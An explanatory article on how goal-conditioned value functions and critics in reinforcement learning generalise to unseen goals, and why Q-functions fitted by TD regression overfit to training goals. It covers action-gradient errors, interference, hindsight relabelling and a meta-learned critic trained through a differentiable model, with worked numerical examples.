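# How learned value functions generalise to unseen goals, and why fitted Q-functions overfit to training goals

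## What does it mean for a value function to generalise to a new goal?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a simulated robot arm, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Many of its methods rely on a value function, a learned estimate of how well the agent will do from its present situation. An ordinary value function serves a single task, but a goal-conditioned value function also takes the goal as an input, so it returns a number for any goal, including goals that never came up in training. Whether that number is useful for guiding the agent depends a good deal on how the function was trained.

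*Model Based Meta Learning of Critics for Policy Gradients* (Bechtle, Righetti and Meier, 2022), a preprint on robot control, reported that value functions fitted by regression, the standard method, failed on goals they were not trained on, whereas a meta-learned critic, which learns from the progress of the policy it trains, kept working. The experiments covered only a toy problem and two simulated arms, with four training goals for each arm and results averaged over five random seeds. "New goal" and "supervised" each have several meanings in this literature that are easy to confuse, so the claim can't be assessed without defining them.

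### States, actions and values

At each time step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. The environment returns a reward r and moves to a next state s′. A policy, written π or μ, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The return is the sum of all discounted future rewards.

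V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent takes any action a in state s and then follows its policy. V* and Q* are the values under the best possible policy. Adding a goal g as an input gives V(s,g) and Q(s,a,g). The goal changes the reward but not the dynamics, since a given torque moves a robot arm the same way whatever the arm is reaching for.

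Take five positions in a row, numbered 1 to 5, and an agent that can step left or right. The agent earns a reward of 1 when it first stands on the goal, and the episode ends there. Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, use the same convention, under which the best value in a deterministic world is simply γ^d, where d is the smallest number of steps to the goal. With γ = 0.9 the values are:

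| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value when the goal is 5 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Value when the goal is 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |

From position 3 with the goal at 5, a step right leads to a state worth 0.9. Discounting by 0.9 for the step gives a Q of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A step left leads to a state worth 0.729, so its Q is 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.656. If the goal moves to 2, the order flips, and Q is 0.729 for right and 0.9 for left.

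Now suppose that the training data cover only the goal at 5. Both γ^|s−g| and γ^(5−s) fit the top row exactly, although the second formula ignores the goal. On the bottom row, the first formula is right everywhere, but an agent following the second would go from position 3 to the wrong end of the line. A value function's behaviour on a new goal therefore depends on something besides its fit to the training goals, whether that is the range of those goals, the form of the network, or the training method.

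The standard route to these values is the Bellman equation, which ties the value of a state and action to the values one step later:

Q*(s,a,g) = E[ r + γ · max over a′ of Q*(s′,a′,g) ]

E is the average over possible next states. Learning algorithms turn the equation into a training rule by computing the right-hand side with the current estimate of Q, then moving Q(s,a,g) slightly towards the result, known as the target. Using an estimate to improve an estimate is called bootstrapping, and it is the basis of temporal-difference (TD) learning.

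### How a critic changes a policy

On the line, the agent can compare two actions and take the better one. A robot arm chooses torques from a continuous range, and finding the best torque would mean solving an optimisation problem at every step. Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, took a cheaper course, which is to shift the policy a little in the direction in which Q rises. Let μ be a policy with adjustable parameters θ. With the goal written in, the update is

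θ_new = θ + α · E[ ∇θ μ(s) · ∇a Q(s,a,g) ], evaluated at a = μ(s)

where α is a step size. This is the chain rule at work. The factor ∇a Q, the action gradient, gives the change in value for a small change in the action. The factor ∇θ μ gives the change in the action for a small change in the parameters. Their product is the change in value for a small change in the parameters.

For example, suppose the agent can move by any distance a, Q is −(s + a − g)², and the policy is a = θs. At s = 3 with θ = 0.2, the agent moves 0.6 and lands at 3.6. For a goal at 5, the action gradient is −2(3.6 − 5) = 2.8 and the policy factor (the derivative of a with respect to θ) is 3, so the product is 8.4. A step size of 0.01 raises θ to 0.284, and the next move from s = 3 is 0.852, which is closer to the required 2. For a goal at 2, the action gradient is −3.2, so the same update lowers θ from 0.2 to 0.104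 and the move shrinks to 0.312. Further updates would make the move negative, because reaching this goal requires a move of −1.

Silver and colleagues proved the deterministic policy gradient theorem, which shows that the formula is the exact gradient of expected return if Q is the true value function of the current policy, even though the formula leaves out how changing the policy changes the states it visits. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, used the theorem in a deep-learning algorithm, DDPG, which solved more than 20 simulated physics tasks with the same network architecture and settings. DDPG trains one neural network as the policy, or actor, and another to estimate Q. Researchers call the second network the critic because its gradient corrects the actor.

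The proviso about the true value function matters because the policy update uses only the critic's slope. Adding a constant to Q leaves the update unchanged. Adding a tiny ripple, say 0.01 × sin(1000a), changes no value by more than 0.01, but it can change the slope by as much as 10, enough to turn the 2.8 above into −7.2 and drive the policy away from its goal. Silver and colleagues warned that an approximate Q may not give an uphill direction. They identified a class of critics that can safely replace the true Q. One of the two conditions is that the critic minimise the squared error in its action gradient, whereas DDPG's critic minimises an error in the values. A critic can therefore estimate returns accurately and still give poor policy updates, or give good updates despite quite inaccurate values.

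### Two ideas from 2015 and 2017

*Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) introduced goal-conditioned value functions in their present form. Earlier systems could keep a separate value function for each goal, but then what the agent learned about one goal didn't help with similar ones. Schaul and colleagues observed that goals resemble one another just as states do, and trained a single network that takes both as input. In small mazes where they had the true values, they fitted the network to them directly. They also trained it by bootstrapping, but learning across goals was then prone to instability, which they countered with lower learning rates or a more constrained output.

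A practical obstacle remained, because an agent that is rewarded only for reaching the goal, and almost never reaches it, has nothing to learn from. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a string of n bits that the agent must turn into a target string by flipping one bit at a time, with a reward of −1 for every step that doesn't produce the target. With 40 bits there are over a trillion strings, so an untrained agent will in practice never see any reward except −1. The paper's method stores each failed attempt a second time, replacing the goal with a state that the agent did reach. If an agent on the line sets out from 3 towards 5 and ends up at 2, the attempt is also stored as a successful example of reaching 2. A standard Q-learning network solved the bit-flipping problem with at most 13 bits, but with hindsight relabelling it could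 solve it with 50. On three simulated tasks with a robot arm (pushing a box, sliding a puck, and picking up and placing a box), DDPG solved all three almost perfectly with relabelling and none without it.

Relabelling is valid because the goal affects the agent's actions but not how the environment responds to them. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) states that the 2017 method also assumes that success is binary and that a known rule maps each state to the goal it achieves. The relabelled data come from a policy that was pursuing a different goal, so the learning algorithm must also be able to learn from experience generated by other policies.

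The 2017 results do not show that value functions generalise widely. Relabelling adds training goals, and when those goals are more spread out, fewer new goals are far from all of them. But every relabelled goal is a place the agent has already been. In the pushing task, Andrychowicz and colleagues sampled the goals uniformly from one 30-centimetre square of the table.

Current methods still feed the state and the goal into one model and still take goals from states reached in recorded trajectories. They differ in how they compute the training targets and in what counts as reaching a goal. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares, 2026) builds directly on this shared approach and lets the user define reaching a goal by chosen variables, such as the position of a cube regardless of the gripper's pose.

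### Three things called supervised learning

When Bechtle and colleagues write of supervised learning of a Q-function, they mean regression on bootstrapped targets. The algorithm minimises the sum over time steps of

( Q(s,a,g) − [ r + γ · Q(s′,a′,g) ] )²

which looks like ordinary regression, with the bracket in the place of the correct answer. The bracket contains Q itself, however, so the answers move as the learner does, and they are wrong wherever Q is wrong at the next step. "Supervised Q-fitting" is a fair name for it so long as one remembers that no supervisor supplies the answers. DDPG trains its critic in this way.

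Monte Carlo regression has fixed targets. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of target. The TD target is the reward plus the discounted estimate at the next step, while the Monte Carlo target is the return that the agent went on to collect. With relabelled goals, that return needs no estimating because, as *VPFlow* (Hu and Xu, 2026) points out, it is a closed formula in d, the number of steps between the state and the relabelled goal on the recorded trajectory. But d counts the steps the agent took, which may be more than it needed. If a recording goes from 3 to 4, back to 3, then to 4 and on to the goal at 5, the Monte Carlo target for stepping right from 3 at the start is 0.9⁴ = 0.656. The correct Q* is 0.81, and Q-learning learns this value because the recording ends with a single step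 from 4 to the goal. *MSPR* (2026) states formally that Monte Carlo returns estimate the value of the behaviour in the data, which generally differs from Q*.

The third usage involves no value function. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) studies methods that train a policy π(a|s,g) to reproduce the action taken in state s, with a later state from the same trajectory as the goal g. This is imitation with relabelled goals, or supervised policy learning. Trained on the wandering recording above, such a policy would learn to step left half the time at position 4, because the agent did so.

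Ghugare and colleagues use the term "supervised learning" differently from Bechtle and colleagues. Ghugare and colleagues contrast supervised learning with TD learning and find that the supervised methods fail on combinations of start and goal absent from training. Bechtle and colleagues contrast supervised learning with meta-learning, and their supervised method is TD learning. The two papers are therefore not joint evidence that "supervised learning generalises badly", because their findings are about opposite sides of Ghugare and colleagues' comparison.

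### Four kinds of novelty

The easiest test uses new goals that lie among or close to the training goals. Schaul and colleagues trained a network on a random half of the goals in a small grid-world with lava squares and found that it gave useful values for the other half. They attributed this to similar goals having similar features and to a training set that covered every part of the space. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, they built one function from value functions for reaching 29 pellets and compared its predictions for 5 other pellets with values learned directly. The match looked good in their pictures, but they reported no score for it.

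Distant goals are harder, and a goal can be distant in either or both of two senses. First, it may lie in a region that contained no training goals. When Schaul and colleagues trained on goals in three rooms of a maze and tested on goals in the fourth, the resulting policy scored 24% (± 8), where random behaviour scores 0% and optimal behaviour 100%. *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restricted training goals to one quadrant of a robot's workspace and tested over the whole workspace. Both methods it compared did worse than when training goals came from everywhere. Second, a goal may be many steps from the start when training covered only short trips. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies this case alone, keeping the dynamics and observations unchanged.

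In a third kind of test, the start and the goal are both familiar but their pairing is new. For example, one recording might run along a line from position 1 to 3 and another from 3 to 5, so that no trajectory contains both 1 and 5. A bootstrapped table can still learn the value of reaching 5 from 1 if the algorithm replays the first recording with 5 as its goal. Position 3 is worth 0.81, so position 2 is worth 0.729 and position 1 is worth 0.656. A Monte Carlo table has no entry for the pair, because no return for it exists. Ghugare and colleagues call success here combinatorial generalisation, also known as stitching. The difference between the two methods is less clear when a neural network replaces the table. Bortkiewicz and colleagues trained agents to carry boxes between adjacent quarters of a board and tested them on diagonal moves. In a second set-up, they tested agents with more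 boxes to move than in training. Monte Carlo methods managed some stitching too, and the gap between them and TD methods was smaller than the gap between small and large networks. The experiments used a small grid with six actions, so they are good evidence against a general rule that only TD methods can stitch, but weaker evidence about robots.

Changing the dynamics is different from changing the goal. The goal may be an old one while the arm has become heavier or longer. Schaul and colleagues would call this a new task, because they define a goal as changing only the reward. The true Q-function changes with the dynamics, so a critic that reproduced the old one perfectly would now be wrong, though it might still be useful. If each step on the line suddenly covered two positions, the value of position 1 for a goal at 5 would rise from 0.656 to 0.81, but stepping right would still be the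 better choice. Success under changed dynamics shows that the critic's ranking of actions still holds, possibly because the change was mild.

### Reusing a policy, or training a fresh one

Most studies test the agent on a new goal without further training. In some, a goal-conditioned policy receives the new goal g and chooses the actions, so a DDPG critic is not used in the test. In others, such as the maze experiments of Schaul and colleagues, the agent chooses actions by their Q-values, so the test measures whether Q ranks actions correctly.

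Bechtle and colleagues instead froze the critic after training and discarded the policy. For each new goal, they started with a randomly initialised policy, let it move the arm, adjusted its parameters along the critic's gradient, and repeated. These updates used no reward. They then measured the squared distance between the arm's final state and the goal. With the meta-learned critic, the policy's only inputs were the joint positions and velocities, so any information about the goal had to reach it through the critic.

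That test is severe because a random policy produces torques and visits states that a competent one never would, and the critic's gradient has to point the right way across enough of them for the policy to improve. A critic that is accurate near a good policy can still fail. DDPG's critic doesn't face this test in ordinary use, where the critic and policy both start untrained and improve together. A poor score for DDPG in these experiments is therefore evidence about how well its critic can train a policy from scratch. It doesn't show how well a goal-conditioned policy trained alongside the critic would have reached the same goals.

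## Why does fitting Q-values by regression overfit to the training goals?

A function overfits when it does well on the examples used to fit it but badly on other, similar examples. A goal-conditioned critic can do this in at least three ways. Regression may fit the Q-values accurately but still get their gradient with respect to the action wrong. TD learning may lead the network to store each value almost separately, so that learning about one input does little to improve its estimates for others. The loss also measures Q's error only at the goals in the training data, so Q's output at other goals depends on how the network happens to generalise. These problems have different remedies, and most of the evidence comes from experiments that did not test new goals.

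### Right values, wrong slopes

Supervised Q-fitting penalises errors in the value of Q at recorded states and actions, and values at a few points do not determine the action gradient. Suppose that in some state the data contain the actions −1, 0 and 1, with returns of −1, 0 and 1. The functions f(a) = a and h(a) = 2a³ − a both fit perfectly:

| Action | −1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(a) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
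| h(a) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Slope of f | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Slope of h | 5 | −1 | 5 |

Both f and h have zero regression loss, but a policy that currently chooses 0 would raise its action if f were the critic and lower it if h were. One more recorded return, at a = 0.5, would distinguish between them, because f gives 0.5 there and h gives −0.25.

D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020), in *How to Learn a Useful Critic?*, worked out how much damage a wrong slope can do. Let δ(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − Q̂(s,a) be the critic's error, where Q^π is the true value function of the current policy π and Q̂ is the critic's estimate of it. Their Proposition 3.1 states that

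‖true policy gradient − estimated policy gradient‖ ≤ L/(1 − γ) · E[ ‖∇a δ(s,a)‖ ], evaluated at a = π(s)

The double bars denote the size of a vector, E averages over the states the policy visits, and L is an upper bound on how fast the policy's action changes with its parameters. The proof uses the deterministic policy gradient theorem, under which each of the two gradients is an average of ∇θ π times an action gradient, taken from Q^π for one and Q̂ for the other. Their difference is the average of ∇θ π times ∇a δ, and the size of ∇θ π is at most L. The factor 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99, converts an average over visited states into a total over time.

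The bound does not depend on the size of δ. If f is the truth and h the estimate, δ is zero at all three data points, but its slope at a = 0 is 2. A small slope error guarantees a nearly correct policy update, but a large one may do no harm. For instance, a critic whose slope is twice the true slope everywhere still points the right way. The bound also covers only the states that the current policy visits, so a small slope error there guarantees nothing for the fresh policies of Bechtle and colleagues.

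The obvious remedy is to train the critic on slopes as well as values, but the agent observes rewards and never sees the slope of the true Q. D'Oro and Jaśkowski therefore borrowed the trick of TD learning and used the critic's own next-step estimate. Their algorithm, MAGE, takes the TD error, r + γQ(s′,π(s′)) − Q(s,a), and differentiates it with respect to the action. Since the action affects the next state, the algorithm has to know how s′ responds to a. It learns a model of the dynamics for this purpose, an ensemble of eight neural networks, and differentiates through it. The critic then minimises

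‖∇a (TD error)‖ + λ · |TD error|

The second term is the ordinary value loss, and MAGE doesn't work without it. On a simulated pendulum, with λ = 0 and the exact dynamics instead of a learned model, the critic's output soon hardly varied with the action at any state, so the policy had almost no gradient to follow. D'Oro and Jaśkowski could not identify the cause. They set λ to 0.2 for their main experiments.

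Their most direct evidence about ordinary TD learning also comes from the pendulum. They froze a random policy, trained only its critic, and compared the critic's action gradient with the true one, computed from the simulator. Over four runs, MAGE's critic became steadily more accurate, while a critic trained on the TD error alone failed completely to predict the gradient. On a set of harder simulated control tasks, MAGE learned at least as fast over the first 100,000 steps as three alternatives, one of which differed only in the critic's loss. With longer training, MAGE's advantage was that it learned faster. On HalfCheetah, a running task, its best average return was 9,661 after 3 million steps, while TD3, a refinement of DDPG that fits values only, reached 9,637 after 10 million.

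So value-only critics can train good policies, which D'Oro and Jaśkowski found surprising given how wrong the gradients were. This is probably because ordinary training corrects the errors. If a wrong gradient leads the policy to a worse action, the agent tries that action, records a low return, and refits the critic. Bechtle and colleagues froze their critics before the test, so wrong gradients could not be corrected.

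Later work supports the diagnosis more than the cure. Schramm, Perrin-Gilbert and Carpentier (2025), in *First-order Sobolev Reinforcement Learning*, used a one-dimensional problem with a known exact solution, so they could measure every error directly. Averages over five seeds for a neural-network critic were:

| Mean squared error in | Values only | Values and slopes |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.0445 | 0.0125 |
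| Action gradient | 0.433 | 0.0214 |
| Policy | 0.0167 | 0.00135 |

Slope matching cut the error in Q by a factor of less than 4, but cut the policy error by a factor of 12 and the gradient error by a factor of 20. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, it made early learning faster and smoother but left overall returns about the same.

*Distributional Value Gradients for Stochastic Environments* (Debes and Tuytelaars, 2026) extends the bound to random returns and tests gradient-trained critics on six control tasks with ten seeds each. Without noise, its method, which learns a distribution of gradients, only matched the value-only baselines. When the robot's observations were randomly rescaled in each episode, the method beat every competitor on three of the six tasks, while MAGE's scores dropped severely on Walker2d and Humanoid. The paper also shows that bootstrapping a gradient is riskier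 than bootstrapping a value. An ordinary Bellman update multiplies errors by at most γ. When the update includes gradients, this limit becomes γκ, where κ grows with how sharply the dynamics and the policy react to small changes. Errors are no longer guaranteed to shrink if γκ is 1 or more.

None of these experiments involved new goals, and an agent with a single fixed goal would have the same problem.

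### Why TD learning tends to memorise

A lookup table holds one number per state, so correcting one entry leaves the others unchanged. A neural network uses the same parameters for all states, so correcting its output for one state also changes its output for others. Researchers call this interference. It can make training unstable, but a network without it could not generalise.

Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, measured interference between two inputs u and v as the inner product of the network's parameter gradients, ∇θ f(u) · ∇θ f(v). If it is positive, a small step along the gradient at u raises f(v) as well as f(u), and if it is zero, f(v) does not change. For the one-parameter function f(x) = θx, the gradient at x is x, so the interference between the inputs 2 and 3 is 6. A step of size 0.01 along the gradient at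 2 raises θ by 0.02 and therefore raises f(3) by 0.01 × 6 = 0.06.

To compare TD learning with supervised learning, the researchers built a game from two image-classification datasets. The agent first sees an 8-by-8-pixel window at the centre of an image. At each step, it can move the window to uncover more of the image or name the class. The game ends when it names the correct class or after 20 steps. Because each image is a separate game, the researchers could train on some images and test on others, as they would with a classifier. They trained Q-learning agents and classifiers with the same network designs, varying the network and training set sizes.

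In the classifiers, interference rose with the generalisation gap, the difference between training and test performance, with a correlation above 0.9. In the Q-learning agents, the relation reversed once the training set was large enough. Among agents trained on sets of the same size, those with lower interference had larger gaps, which suggests that they were memorising. When Bengio and colleagues pooled all the set sizes, however, the reversed trend was too weak to be clear. Ordinary regression tasks gave similar results, so part of the difference may come from predicting numbers rather than classes. The size of the training set mattered far more than interference did, with correlations stronger than −0.91 in nearly all the experiments, which is relevant when interpreting a study that trains on four goals.

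Bengio and colleagues' experiments on three Atari games isolate the effect of bootstrapping better. They used recordings of a trained agent, updating a network at one state and measuring how the TD loss changed at states up to 30 steps before and after it. When the network was learning fixed targets, the loss also fell at neighbouring states, mostly within about 10 steps. With Q-learning's moving targets, this benefit was less than a tenth as large. One of the fixed targets had exactly the form of a TD target, but took the next value from a network that had already finished training. Learning from this target behaved like plain regression, so the problem seems to come from learning from an unfinished estimate rather than from the Bellman equation itself.

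An unfinished estimate can stop learning from spreading because its errors may change sign from one state to the next. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, there are no rewards, γ is 1, and the network's predictions along a trajectory are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. Each prediction is 1 below the next, so every state has the same error, and raising one value helps its neighbours. If the predictions are instead 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, the errors are just as large but alternate in sign, so an update that spreads to the neighbours makes half of them worse. Across agents trained on Ms. Pac-Man, interference and this alternation in sign tended to rise together (a correlation of 0.71), and agents with a lot of both scored much worse.

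*Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* explains why TD learning would concentrate on such jagged errors in the first place. In this paper, Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022) break the error in a value function into patterns over the states. Each pattern has a number λ (unrelated to the λ in MAGE), which says how the pattern carries over from one state to the next. A constant error has λ = 1, and an error that flips sign at every step has λ = −1. For a lookup table, each pattern shrinks over training time t as

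exp( −t · (1 − γλ) )

With γ = 0.99, the constant error shrinks at a rate of 0.01 and the alternating error at 1.99, which is 199 times faster. If every value is 10 too low, the target for each state is 9.9 too low, so the TD error is only 0.1. If the values are alternately 10 too high and 10 too low, the TD error is 19.9 in magnitude. TD learning compares neighbouring values, so an error they share produces very little TD error. Monte Carlo regression compares each value with an observed return, so all patterns of error shrink at the same rate.

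A neural network generalises best along smooth patterns, but the targets in TD learning become smooth only late in training. Lyle and colleagues argue that a network trained early on rapidly varying targets learns to keep its updates local, and that its updates stay local afterwards. In one test, they trained networks on rapidly varying functions and then on the value function of a simple driving task, and the networks interpolated badly between the training states.

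To test whether full-scale agents memorise, Lyle and colleagues updated a network on one recorded transition at a time and measured how its predictions changed at the other recorded states. The results form a matrix with one row per update. A lookup table gives a diagonal matrix of full rank, and a function with a single parameter gives a matrix of rank one, so a higher rank means more memorising. Agents trained by Q-learning on Atari games with frequent rewards ended up close to the lookup table, with less interference than a network with random parameters. Agents that received no reward, and so had no jagged targets to fit, kept a low rank. In ProcGen, a suite of 16 games with computer-generated levels, a critic trained purely by TD had a higher rank than the policy networks in every game, at least early in training.

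If the damage happens early in training, a new network trained to reproduce a finished network's outputs should avoid it. Lyle and colleagues tested this method, called distillation, on four Atari games. They trained new networks to copy either the original network's Q-values or its chosen actions. Both kinds of copy changed their decisions less than the original did when the researchers added noise to the screen or blended two screens together. The networks that copied actions were the most robust, and they matched or nearly matched the original's score in three of the four games.

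On ProcGen, the teachers were PPO agents that had seen only 10 levels of each game. PPO learns a policy directly, but these agents trained it in the same network as a value estimate, so TD errors shaped both. The distilled policies did clearly better than their teachers on new levels in five games (bigfish, caveflyer, chaser, climber and bossfight), and the effect varied considerably from game to game. Lyle and colleagues distilled policies here, and did not distil a goal-conditioned critic or check whether distillation improves action gradients.

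In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) have since proved, under certain assumptions, a bound on how well a distilled policy performs in new environments. According to the bound, it should help to combine several distilled policies into an ensemble and to train them on as much data from the training environments as possible. An ensemble distilled on diverse data generalised significantly better than the original agent.

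*Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) reports that with small networks, training on larger batches lowers the TD error on the training data but raises it on held-out data. Larger networks can use larger batches before this happens. To find out why, the researchers trained a second, passive critic on the main network's targets and varied the sizes of the two networks separately. Enlarging the main network helped much more than enlarging the passive critic. This suggests that the overfitting occurs mainly because small networks produce targets that generalise poorly, and a network that fits those targets closely also learns their errors. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) also found that larger batches did not help.

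This seems to conflict with Bengio and colleagues' finding that larger networks had less interference under TD learning, which should make them memorise more. The two studies measured different things, and a larger network may produce targets good enough to outweigh its more local updates. Even so, a larger network is now a plausible remedy for some of the overfitting that had seemed inherent to TD learning.

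Local updates can also be useful. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions* (2025) changes the network so that an update at one state leaves other states nearly untouched. TD targets keep moving, so a network with strong interference keeps overwriting what it has learned. The change is meant to prevent this and so make learning more efficient. Lyle and colleagues also accept that weak interference may make training more stable. An agent that only has to master its training goals might do better by memorising.

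These results all concern states, and applying them to goals takes an extra step. A TD update keeps the goal fixed, so the target for one goal never uses the value of another. By the formula above, an error that shifts all the values for one goal equally counts as smooth, however unevenly it varies between goals, and TD learning corrects it slowly. This error is harmless because it doesn't change the action gradient. The risk to new goals comes from the shared network. If it has learned to keep updates local across states, it probably keeps them local across goals too, but none of these experiments tested that.

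### Goals that the loss never covers

Even a critic with perfect action gradients at its training goals can fail at others. Suppose an agent at position 0 makes a single move a and should land on g. The correct value is −(a − g)², or −a² + 2ag − g² when multiplied out. Now replace the g in the middle term by 2g³ − g:

−a² + 2a(2g³ − g) − g²

If the training goals are −1, 0 and 1, the two formulas and their action gradients agree at all three for every action. For a goal at 0.5, however, the second formula is highest at a = −0.25, so a policy that followed it would move away from the goal. MAGE's loss would not reveal this mistake. Comparing how the two formulas change with the goal would reveal it, because at g = 0 the derivative with respect to g is 2a for the first and −2a for the second.

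Levine and Feizi (2023), in *Goal-Conditioned Q-learning as Knowledge Distillation*, built an algorithm on this comparison. Knowledge distillation is the general name for training a student network to reproduce a teacher's function. Levine and Feizi treat each Q-learning update as a case of it. For a given state and action, the target is a function of the goal and plays the teacher, while the current Q plays the student. (Lyle and colleagues distil a finished network once, whereas here the teacher is the learner's own latest estimate.) Standard training copies the teacher's value at one goal at a time. The new method, ReenGAGE, also copies its slope with respect to the goal, by adding a penalty for any mismatch in

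∇g Q(s,a,g) = E[ ∇g R(s′,g) + γ · ∇g Q(s′,π(s′,g),g) ]

where R is the reward. This equation is simply the derivative of the Bellman equation. Because the goal doesn't affect the dynamics, the algorithm can take s′ from the recording and differentiate everything else. Changing the action does change the next state, which is why MAGE had to learn a model of the dynamics. If the agent is rewarded only on reaching the goal, the reward's slope is zero nearly everywhere else, and the method applies the penalty only to steps that miss the goal. In random environments that selection biases the estimate.

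A slope with respect to a d-dimensional goal contains d numbers, so the benefit should grow with d. In the main test, an agent had ten steps to reach a point in a d-dimensional box, where a random position had about a 1 in 50^d chance of counting as a success. Over 20 seeds, the new method clearly outperformed DDPG with hindsight relabelling at d = 10 and d = 20. It also greatly sped up learning on a task where a simulated hand must move its fingertips to given positions (d = 15, five seeds). When the penalty had too much weight, though, the success rate rose at first and then fell. The method brought no improvement on a task of turning a block in the hand (d = 7).

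Levine and Feizi also proved a result for an artificial environment in which an unknown rotation distorts the agent's actions. The number of recorded steps needed grows at least as d² for standard DDPG training, but only as d for their method. A rotation in d dimensions has d(d − 1)/2 unknowns, or 190 when d = 20. Standard training gets one number from each step, which settles about one unknown, while their method gets d numbers, which settle many more. The proof makes the strong assumption that the learner is given the form of the correct Q and has to find only the rotation.

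These experiments show faster learning of goals from the training range, but they did not test on a held-out region of goals. Matching slopes would expose the faulty formula above, but slopes at the training goals give little information about goals far from all of them.

*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* removes the sampling problem for a finite list of goals. The network receives only the state and returns a Q-value for every combination of goal and action, so each recorded step updates all the goals together. It has no output for goals outside the list, so it cannot generalise to new ones.

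Hindsight relabelling also improves coverage, but it can reduce it too. Liu and Jing (2026), in *Hierarchical Time-Aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning*, studied agents in which a high-level policy sets subgoals for a low-level one. HIRO, an established method for such agents, relabels old recordings with whichever subgoal best explains the recorded actions under the current low-level policy. After relabelling, only 27.9% of the training examples kept the subgoal the high-level policy had chosen. In the rest, the chosen subgoal received no direct target, although the high-level policy still needed an estimate of its value.

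Liu and Jing's other experiment shows that missing targets are a problem for actions as well. For each combination of state and subgoal, they trained critics on the returns of two actions and tested them on a third. On one version of a reaching task, a standard Q-network's average error on the third action was 8.50. With the same data, a network that added an action-specific correction to a value shared by all actions had an error of 1.13. Changing the form of the network had a large effect, but the result comes from three trained policies, and better estimates did not always lead to better choices of subgoal.

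Of the three problems, only coverage has a version specific to goals, because of how it can be remedied. A recorded step can be reused for any goal, and finding the slope with respect to the goal requires no model of the world. Wrong slopes and memorisation would also affect an agent with only one goal. Poor coverage can't explain the result of Bechtle and colleagues, because the meta-learned critic kept working even though it had the same four training goals, which leave most of the arm's workspace uncovered. Wrong slopes are a better explanation, since DDPG's critic was trained to predict values, whereas the meta-learned critic was trained to improve a policy, which it can do only through its slopes. Memorisation may also have contributed, because DDPG's critic learned from its own changing estimates, and the experiments did not separate the two effects.

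## How can a critic be trained by the progress of the policy it teaches?

Bechtle and colleagues' algorithm uses a critic to update a policy, simulates the updated policy to measure how close it gets to the goal, and then changes the critic so that the same update would have brought the policy closer. Researchers call this bi-level optimisation because optimising the critic involves optimising the policy within it. It is a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn, because the outer optimisation produces the signal that the inner one learns from.

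The critic in this method is a neural network M_φ(s,a,g) with parameters φ and the same inputs as a goal-conditioned Q-function. Its output is a loss, so gradient descent updates the policy to reduce it.

### One round of training

The algorithm needs a few training goals and a differentiable model f, which is a function that predicts the next state from the current state and action and whose derivatives a computer can calculate. Training starts with random values of φ and repeats four steps for each goal g:

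1. Create a policy π_θ with random parameters θ, run it for T time steps, and record the states and actions.
2. Update the policy with the critic (the inner update): θ_new = θ − α · ∇θ Σ M_φ(s_t, π_θ(s_t), g)
3. Run the updated policy in the model and compute the task loss L. For the robot arms this is (s_T − g)², the squared distance between the final state and the goal.
4. Update the critic (the outer update): φ_new = φ − η · ∇φ L(θ_new)

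Here α and η are step sizes, and the sum runs over the recorded time steps. The formula for the task loss does not contain φ, but L depends on φ all the same, because a different critic would have produced a different θ_new. The chain rule separates the two links:

dL/dφ = dL/dθ_new · dθ_new/dφ

The second factor comes from differentiating the inner update. The old θ is random and does not depend on φ, which leaves

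dθ_new/dφ = −α · Σ ∇θ π_θ(s_t) · ∂/∂φ [ ∇a M_φ(s_t,a_t,g) ]

The square bracket contains the critic's gradient with respect to the action. Training can change the critic only through this gradient, because the scores themselves don't enter the calculation. Adding any function of the state and goal alone to M would leave every policy update unchanged, so nothing in the training makes M an estimate of the return.

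### Why the model is needed only in training

The other factor, dL/dθ_new, measures how the final distance from the goal would change if the policy changed slightly. A recording of the arm can't supply it directly, because the recording shows where the arm went and not where a slightly different torque would have taken it. The model can. The derivative of (s_T − g)² is 2(s_T − g) · ds_T/dθ, and the last part builds up from ds_0/dθ = 0, one time step after another:

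ds_(t+1)/dθ = ∂f/∂s · ds_t/dθ + ∂f/∂a · da_t/dθ

The first term carries earlier changes forward, and the second adds the effect of the changed action. Both need derivatives of f. For the arms, Bechtle and colleagues used an analytical model of the robot's dynamics, though they note that a model learned from data or a differentiable simulator would also do. (MAGE differentiates through a model too, but in order to correct the slope of a TD error, and this algorithm has no TD error.)

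After training, φ stays fixed, and learning a new policy takes only the first two steps, repeated many times. The inner update uses the states the arm visited, the goal, the critic's action gradient and the derivative of the policy network, none of which involves f. Any information from the model about how a torque now affects the arm's position later must therefore already be stored in φ.

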